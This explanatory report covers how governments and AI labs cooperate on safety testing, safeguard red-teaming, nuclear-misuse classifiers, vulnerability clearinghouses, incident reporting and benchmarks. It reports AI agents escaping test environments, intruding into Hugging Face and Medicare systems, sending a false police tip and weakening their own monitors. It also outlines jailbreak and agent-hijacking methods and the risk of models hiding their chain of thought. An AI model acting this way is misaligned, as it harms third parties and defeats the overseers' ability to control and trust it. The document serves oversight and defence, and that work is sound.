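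In its simplest form, PySyft lets a company load confidential information onto a server, where an outside researcher can send a question without seeing the information. Testing a frontier model is harder, because the lab wants to keep its model secret and the testers want to keep their questions secret. The solution is a *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The lab puts in the model, the testers put in their questions, and both sides approve the program that will put the questions to the model. The enclave runs the program, and the testers get the results.

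In August 2026, Google DeepMind piloted a double-blind evaluation with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, the auditing nonprofit AVERI and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small and already on the market, but both sides had real secrets at stake, which was new. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

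This method suits a fixed list of questions better than it suits red-teaming, because engineers need to see an attack before they can fix the weakness it exploits. The enclaves in the pilot also ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the technical proof that Google could not look inside. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that such tools needed to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone could rely on them at scale. But the alternatives are also slow. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that outside studies typically require lengthy legal agreements, a visit to a secure facility, or tight limits on what researchers may ask.

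### Testing a capability: UK AISI's cyber range

To learn whether a model can break into a network, testers have to let it try. UK AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which experts have set up a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which showed that containment is essential. On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had made to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

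One of the ranges, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

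Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average is informative because a count of completed runs doesn't distinguish an attempt that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 2.

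The result probably understates the model's ability in one respect, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. But the test was also too easy, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

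A failure can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The institute later received a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute concluded that a later version of a model can meaningfully change the estimate of what frontier models can do, even without a new release. A review that ends when the testers submit their report would miss such a change.

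### How much can ten runs show?

The newer version finished twice as many runs of "The Last Ones", but ten runs each are too few to show that it was really better at it. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. By the standard exact method, that range is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Any rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

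Two intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. The two versions finished 9 of 20 runs between them. Given that total, if they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Testers would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a true rise from 30% to 60%. The "Cooling Tower" result is also evidence that the newer version was stronger, so UK AISI may well be right about the improvement. But an official who saw only "3 of 10" and "6 of 10" should not conclude that the danger had doubled.

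Rare failures create a different problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. If a team can complete ten runs a day, the time available makes a large difference:

| Working days | Runs | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 39% |
| 20 | 200 | 87% |
| 30 | 300 | 95% |

After a week, then, the team would more likely than not have seen nothing wrong. If 50 runs show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as almost 6%, and after 300 clean runs it could still be as high as about 1%. Even 1% is a lot for a popular product, because a million runs of the same kind of task would produce about 10,000 failures.

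These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one task 300 times gives a good estimate of how the model performs on that task, but reveals little about how it would do on others. OpenAI acknowledges in the ChatGPT Agent report that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when the set of problems is small, because they reflect variation across repeated attempts at the same problems but don't fully account for variation across different problems.

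UK AISI has the same difficulty with long tasks. It tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI therefore couldn't measure how far the model's abilities extended beyond the test.

Studies with human subjects need large samples too. OpenAI had contractors with no background in biology take quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without it and 50.5% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none. With groups of 33 to 48 people, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

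More runs take money and computing power, so it makes sense to concentrate them where the answer is still uncertain. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, to help evaluators do that. For safeguards, however, the average failure rate is often the wrong measure, because an attacker can choose the most promising method and keep trying. If an attack works half the time and the attempts are independent, two tries give a 75% chance of at least one success.

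### Three tests of safeguards

CAISI found an attack with about that success rate on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Early access had helped its team understand how the product was built, but the team red-teamed the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

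At first, CAISI thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then got around those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The complete attack worked about 50% of the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The attack combined conventional software flaws with weaknesses specific to AI, so experts in only one of these areas might have missed it. The security test succeeded and the fix was impressively fast, but customers already had the product, so this was not an example of a government stopping a problem before release.

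UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted longer and went deeper. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute received:

- prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitors
- the option of switching off individual protections to test the others separately

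OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could keep working. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

In response to UK AISI's dozen or more reports, OpenAI repaired software, retrained filters and changed how it enforced its policies. The institute also tested the complete product and found places where harmful material could pass in or out unchecked. By the time ChatGPT Agent was released, government testers had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI says it patched all seven.

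OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The institute could still find universal attacks at the end of the period, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary user who tried the same thing would probably have been banned first. OpenAI had some evidence for this, because when it sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, reviewers banned every account that was active in the exercise. A determined attacker could open new accounts, though.

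For comparison, the private group FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. It found three weaknesses, each of which let testers past some layers of the safeguards but not all, and warned that heavy reliance on monitoring could create a single point of failure. The difference between its results and UK AISI's can't be attributed to testing time alone, because UK AISI also had information that real attackers lack.

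Both government institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get harmful answers from its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of cooperation, which began with consultations and grew into continuing access. The institutes tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses before and after release.

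The testers received early versions of the filters, documents about their design and known weaknesses, detailed content rules, and live classifier scores. They also got models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defenses. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

Some attacks misled the filters with false information, and others disguised harmful text so that the filters did not recognize it. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and trained its filters to recognize more kinds of disguise. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because patching that method alone would have left similar attacks possible. When Anthropic published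 its account in September 2025, it was still using the most recent jailbreak to make improvements.

Anthropic's account is the hardest of the three to assess because it omits the number of weaknesses and attempts, the dates of the fixes, and any measure of how much stronger the filters became. But the redesign is a good sign that the testing mattered, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a working system just for appearances.

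### Publication or silence

Nearly all the details of these three tests come from the companies, which had reason to present the cooperation as a success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the British institute received in-depth access, including to tools and safeguard details that are not public. It refers readers to the companies' own posts for the findings.

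Attack details are worth keeping secret even after a fix, because a similar method may work on another product. OpenAI left out details of attacks in another part of its red-teaming to avoid helping future attackers. Capability results are easier to publish. UK AISI could disclose how many steps Mythos Preview completed, how many tokens it used and what the range lacked, without explaining how to break into anything.

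Casper and colleagues argue that people need to know what access auditors had and which methods they used to interpret an audit properly. For a safeguard test, a short public record could give the model version, the level of access, the number of days and attempts, and whether the testers tried again after the fix. OpenAI and Anthropic published much of the information about model version and access. Neither said how many attempts the testers made, so readers can't tell how much effort it took to find a universal jailbreak.

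## How are secret threat knowledge, vulnerabilities and incidents shared?

A government test gives one lab findings about one model. Labs also need to know what weapon-makers are looking for, which software flaws remain unfixed, and what has gone wrong at other companies. This knowledge is harder to share because its holders often have good reason to keep it secret.

The difficulty of sharing information is clearest with nuclear weapons. Government specialists know which questions should worry an AI lab, but that knowledge is classified. They would like to see what people ask the lab's model, but the lab has to protect its users' privacy.

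### A nuclear filter tested on invented conversations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile, found a way around this with Anthropic. The two began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

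The two sides then worked in a loop, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
2. Starting from example prompts supplied by NNSA, the company generated hundreds of *synthetic* prompts, some harmful and some harmless. No user had written them, so they exposed nobody's private conversation.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
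4. The company adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

NNSA therefore never had to read customers' chats or show Anthropic any weapons secrets. But the list presumably leaves out whatever was too sensitive to declassify, so the filter might miss a question about those subjects that NNSA's own staff would immediately recognize as dangerous.

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic says 96.2% of all labels were correct.

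### What zero false positives can show

A false positive here is a harmless conversation that the filter flags as dangerous. Only harmless prompts can produce one, so the number of harmless prompts matters more than the total. Anthropic did not give that number, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, and its overall error rate was 3.8%. If it made no other mistakes, about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052) and about 27% were harmless.

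So only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or between 80 and 100 if the total was not far above 300. The published figures would all fit, for example, a set of 231 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and 85 harmless ones.

The filter raised no false alarms on 85 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The table shows how likely a filter with a noticeable false-alarm rate would be to pass the same test.

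| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 85 prompts | False alarms in 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 100 |
| 1% | 43% | 1,000 |
| 3.5% | 5% | 3,500 |

These differences matter because real attempts to get help with a bomb are surely rare. Suppose ten such attempts were mixed in with the 100,000 harmless conversations, and the filter caught nine or ten of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one flag in twelve would be genuine. At 1%, only about one in a hundred would be, and reviewers might start to skim. The test can rule out a filter with a very high false-alarm rate, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

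The calculation also assumes that the prompts resembled what people write and that the classifier had not seen them before. Both assumptions are doubtful, because Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback and, Axios reports, used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If the final test used prompts that had already shaped the classifier, the score would be too high.

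The missed 5.2% is less worrying because Anthropic uses the classifier to monitor conversations, so it can flag a conversation each time an attacker rephrases a question. If the misses were independent, someone who asked three harmful questions would escape notice on all three only about once in 7,000 cases. But the misses probably aren't independent, since someone whose way of writing gets past the classifier once may well get past it again. Also, when Anthropic announced the classifier, it was checking only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

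### What happened with real users

The classifier began producing false alarms once it was used on real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which provides context that a single exchange lacks. A filter that produces some false alarms can still be useful if the second check is accurate and takes little effort.

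Anthropic also reports an accidental test in which some of its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier identified them. This is better evidence than another run on synthetic prompts, because the testers had not designed their prompts for this classifier. But they were professionals writing prompts meant to look alarming, and a patient engineer who split a project into dull technical questions would be harder to spot. Anthropic's account gives no error rate for real traffic, and nobody can count the harmful conversations the classifier missed without finding them some other way.

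The method could probably work in other fields, as Anthropic suggests, though nuclear weapons may be unusually well suited to it. One agency holds much of the relevant knowledge, and few people have an everyday reason to ask about bomb design. In biology, many more researchers and students ask legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones, so the same false-alarm rate would interrupt more useful work.

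Anthropic said it would share its filtering approach with other labs, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those labs could easily adopt it. But adoption is voluntary, and someone who can't get help building a bomb from Claude can try a model without the filter.

### Taking the model to the experts

When an agency cannot write a list that is both useful and safe to share, it can bring the model to the specialists instead. This is one purpose of the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the interagency group that takes part in CAISI's tests.

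In the earlier example of the dangerous microbe, a specialist from another agency could question the model inside a facility where the questions would stay secret. The specialist could ask about the steps that held back real weapons programs and judge whether the answers would have helped.

The difficulty arises again after the test. The government can tell the lab that its model gives serious help with a late stage of weapons work, but perhaps not which answers gave that help. The lab's engineers would then know there was a problem but not what to retrain. A warning that vague might justify delaying a launch or restricting a whole subject, but a precise filter would still need something like NNSA's list, prepared for people without a clearance.

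### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Software flaws are kept secret for a different reason. Whoever first learns of an unrepaired flaw can exploit it, so the finder wants to tell only the people who can fix it. The usual method is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to repair it, and the public hears about it afterwards.

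AI strains this system because models can find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Many widely used programs are open-source, so anyone can read and reuse the code, and volunteers with little time or money often maintain them. In 2021, a single open-source bug left hundreds of millions of devices open to hackers (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

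Executive Order 14409 therefore told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Under section 2(d), as printed in the Federal Register, it has three tasks:

- to coordinate the search for flaws, so that several teams don't scan the same software
- to find flaws and confirm that they are real
- to decide which repairs are most urgent, and help coordinate and distribute them

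The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. The Congressional Research Service gives the deadline as 2 July. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

Suppose three companies use their models to examine a free program that hospitals rely on, and all three find the same flaw. Without coordination, the program's two volunteer maintainers would receive three long reports about it, mixed in with mistaken ones. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the duplicates, throw out the mistakes and pass on one confirmed report. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would then work together on the most urgent repairs.

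Gold Eagle is operating, at least as a place to send reports. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing flaws. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a tool that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then open a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

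There is much less evidence that the other parts work. The White House announcement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. Officials declined to name the companies involved and have not described the membership clearly. The White House referred to open-source software partners, while Reuters, in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, took the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to mean developers of open-source AI models. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to repair first.

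That more modest benefit seems plausible, because Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch. The article added that the administration had not explained who would run the system day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

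The missing detail about data protection is more serious, because a central store of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Companies also have to consider their legal position, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises them to settle questions such as liability and confidentiality before joining such programs.

Mondaq also describes rival efforts by the Linux Foundation, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, and several states. With more people looking for flaws, defenders should find more of them. But a clearinghouse can remove only the duplicates it receives, so the maintainers in the example could still get one report from Gold Eagle and two from elsewhere.

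### Sharing among competitors

Gold Eagle deals mainly with weaknesses in ordinary software. Labs have a private channel for weaknesses in the AI models themselves, the Frontier Model Forum, which is the industry body Anthropic planned to share its nuclear work through. The forum's member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation given at a NIST workshop in May 2026, describes what members share through the channel. They share information about flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, and about threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a lab's systems or manipulate its model. They also share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or advanced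 hacking.

Competing AI companies might warn each other about universal jailbreaks. If a jailbreak that works on one company's model is likely to work on another's, a private warning lets the second company repair its safeguards before attackers try it there. The first company gives away little of commercial value and can expect a warning in return next time. Companies have less incentive to share what an unreleased model can do, because that may also reveal how far ahead they are.

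The forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, which its presentation distinguishes from information sharing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after something has gone wrong, usually within a set time. The forum warns governments against designing sharing arrangements that accidentally create a duty to report. If any warning to a competitor could start an official case, a company's lawyers might want its engineers to send fewer warnings.

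That is a reasonable concern, although the forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting. A private exchange also doesn't help people outside the industry. If a lab's agent breaks into someone's computer, the lab's competitors may hear about it before the owner does.

### Whom to tell about an incident, and when

Several labs said in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such cases. The practices apply mainly to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

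The practices introduce the term *control incident* for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the rules or security measures that limit its task or keep humans in charge. One example is an agent making unauthorized payments while testing accounting software. The payments would not qualify if a criminal had caused them by hiding instructions in a web page, because the agencies count instructions from an attacker too. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

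National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA together show whom the agencies want a company to tell:

- **The owners of affected systems.** This includes systems that the agent merely passed through on the way to its target. Their security teams should get timelines and transcripts.
- **CISA and law enforcement**, wherever existing law requires a report.
- **CAISI and the NSA's AI unit.** These reports are voluntary, come after any mandatory ones, and cover near-misses too. They should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it damaged.
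- **The public**, where appropriate and "as early as feasible".

Neither summary mentions a deadline in hours or days, so a company that spent three months investigating could argue that it had told people as soon as feasible. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident.

There is a case for allowing some time. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no room for proper analysis. Under the practices, companies should have humans verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family than the one involved. They should also preserve the model's weights, its reasoning and the logs of what it tried to do, because an AI system may act differently when investigators try to repeat the event. Participants at NIST's May workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's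 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The owner of a compromised system needs to know about the intrusion much sooner than an analyst needs to finish a report on it. Within hours, the owner could change passwords, save logs that would otherwise expire, and check whether the intruder was still there. A brief first notice followed by a full report would meet both needs, and even a voluntary document could set a deadline for the first notice.

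TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the practices from the victims' side. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. He believes the true total is over 80. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the advice on preparing for an incident wasn't written for them.

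He sells security services to the kind of organization he is worried about, and his higher figure is his own tally. His criticism is only partly fair, since the practices do ask labs to notify victims. His recommendation that victims keep their own records is more useful, because agents have sometimes weakened the systems meant to monitor them. A log on the victim's computers may be the only record that the agent had no chance to alter.

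### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. An Australian inquiry is examining the case.

The delay had two parts with different remedies. Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn what its agent had done and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

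A deadline of 72 hours after discovery, like the one in the Senate bill, would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days. The Australian government would still have gone at least 47 days without knowing. Shortening the delay before discovery requires better monitoring at the lab, or logs at the portal that show an unusual visitor.

The TechRadar article also cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days, and says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened either delay. It might even give a careless company a reason to look less carefully for incidents, unless the rule also required monitoring.

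The October practices came too late for the Medicare case, but they address both parts of the delay. Under them, companies should monitor agents at every level, from the model's reasoning to its network traffic, and plant *canaries*, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. The lab should also notify the affected party directly, which matters when that party is a foreign government. A report sent only to CAISI and the NSA would have reached the Australian government only if American officials had chosen to pass it on.

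NIST is still working on the details. In November it published a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise its general guide to handling computer incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without anyone attacking them. It will also study what information organizations need to share after such an event.

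Participants wanted contracts to state more clearly when an AI supplier must tell its customers about an incident. Such clauses would help a hospital that buys an agent from a lab, but not the owner of a website that the agent accesses without permission, because that owner has no contract with the lab.

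## How are joint research and standards made?

NIST will publish drafts of its guidance on incidents and take public comment, which is slower than testing one model before its launch. But the guidance can outlast any single model, and people who took no part in the work can use it. Governments and companies make three main products in this way, which differ in who pays, who owns the result and who can use it.

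| Product | Who pays | Who owns it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test | The company and the agency each cover their own work | Depends on their agreement | Whoever holds the questions; others see the scores |
| Research paper | The authors' employers, or a grant | Usually the authors or a publisher | Anyone who can get a copy |
| Voluntary standard | Participants, through their staff's time, and often taxpayers | The body that publishes it | Any organization that adopts it, sometimes for a fee |

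### DualChem, a test of ambiguous chemistry

In February 2025, the American institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Scale sells training data and evaluation services. The two signed a cooperative research and development agreement. NIST later announced the same kind of agreement with OpenMined. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and expertise under these agreements, but not pay its partner. The partners can agree in advance on who owns any inventions.

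Scale AI originally said developers of any size could have a model tested once and, if they wished, share the results with a global network of safety institutes. It named math, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. But the partnership's first benchmark, published 20 months later on 28 October 2026, was about chemistry. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

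The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists wrote the questions, PhD-level reviewers checked them, and government specialists helped decide the scope and categories. The questions are *dual-use*, meaning the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful aims. Older safety tests mostly use openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize.

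Scale ran the test on about 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reported that, in a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help.

That is a large uplift, but it doesn't show how much a novice would gain, which Sehwag told FedScoop was one of the things Scale wanted to study. Someone without a chemistry degree might gain less, because they couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, or more, because they would start from a lower score. The graduates with help also did worse than the best model alone, possibly because they used a weaker model or rejected good advice. And it would take more work to turn a correct written answer into a procedure that works in a laboratory.

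Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Suppose a model flags 300 of the 600 questions as sensitive, then answers 270 of those and 285 of the rest. It has answered 90% of the flagged questions and 95% of the others, so flagging a question has almost no effect on whether the model answers it.

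A model can be right to answer a question it has flagged, since chemists need answers to many questions that a criminal might also ask. But the models' ratings of how serious a question was also matched the experts' only weakly, so a company that told its model to refuse whatever it flagged would block useful work and still let some dangerous requests through. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough.

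### Why the questions stay secret, and why they wear out

Scale kept DualChem's questions away from models. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own because models *overfit* to widely distributed ones, doing well on the test without having the general ability behind it. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark from a company that automates laboratory work, also argues for non-public data, noting that existing chemistry tests generally rely on public databases, whose contents can leak into a model's training.

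A leak could mislead officials about a model's abilities or its safety. A model that had memorized the answers would look more capable than it was. If its developer had trained it to refuse those particular questions, it would look safer than it was, because a slightly reworded request might still get through.

Each use of DualChem on a developer's servers carries some risk of leaking its secret questions, which a secure enclave could reduce. Because the questions are secret, outside chemists also can't check whether they are any good.

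Even a test that never leaks becomes less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this with *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that one question gives about the model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of getting it right. At a 95% chance, the question gives only about a fifth as much.

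By that measure, DualChem could be informative, because the average score is 50%. But that average could include many questions that every model answers correctly and many that none can, and neither kind helps to rank the models. In biology, Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. An agency therefore needs a steady supply of hard new questions, which one benchmark in 20 months will not provide. Later benchmarks may come faster now that the partnership exists.

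### What Scale stands to gain

Fenkell said Scale could "easily" build more tests in any field the government cared about. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) had already argued for giving the company a larger role, calling third-party evaluators the "backbone" of a proposed national system. In that system, the government would choose the risks and interpret the results, the evaluators would build and run the tests, and developers would provide early access to their models. Scale has also made an agreement with Korea's AI Safety Institute.

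Much of the argument is sound. Scale points out that developers largely control which of their models' risks get tested and what the government learns, and a specialist company may well build a benchmark faster than a small agency. But Scale would profit from the system it recommends, and a report that existing tests miss important dangers helps it sell new tests. Scale also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, took a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in June 2025.

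These interests don't show that DualChem is biased, and the government specialists had a say in its design. A sensible precaution would be for CAISI, or a group with no business in the industry, to rerun part of the test and check the scoring.

### Britain's research agreement with Google DeepMind

UK AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's models since the institute was founded in November 2023. In December 2025 the two agreed to do more basic research together, as part of the company's wider partnership with the British government. Under the research memorandum, they share data and ideas and publish jointly, and the company offers access to its proprietary models, according to Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*.

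The company listed three subjects:

- **Monitoring models' reasoning.** Researchers look for ways to spot bad intentions or mistakes in what a model writes while working on a problem.
- **Social and emotional effects.** A model might follow its instructions correctly and still harm the well-being of the person using it.
- **Effects on the economy.** Models attempt simulated work tasks that experts have checked and scored. Researchers then sort the tasks by features such as complexity, to help predict long-term effects on jobs.

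The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and third as initial areas. The institute may have planned to start the emotional research later.

The work on reasoning bears most directly on the tests described earlier, in which UK AISI read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a model planned to cheat on a task, the plan might appear there before it acted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity to spot misbehaviour, because later training could teach models to reason in ways that people cannot follow, or to write harmless-looking steps that hide the real ones. This warning about how labs should develop models came jointly from researchers at a government body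 (UK AISI), three competing companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and several independent groups.

Monitoring can also fail in a simpler way. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that a model can appear faithful, meaning its written steps look like an honest account of its reasoning, and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. How easy the models were to monitor differed sharply between model families.

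The memorandum's own results are harder to identify, partly because one year is a short time for basic research. The paper by Korbak and colleagues came out five months before the memorandum, and neither announcement promised a number of papers or a date. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, counted norms around chain of thought among the highlights of their safety team at Google DeepMind, but the summary covers nearly two years of work. The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program* names UK AISI as a collaborator on preventing biological misuse. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The relationship is clearly active, but none of these activities can be confidently credited to the research memorandum.

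### Paying outsiders: the Alignment Project

UK AISI also funds research by people outside government and the labs. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million. *Alignment* research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work. The first funders included the British and Canadian governments, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon also offered computing time.

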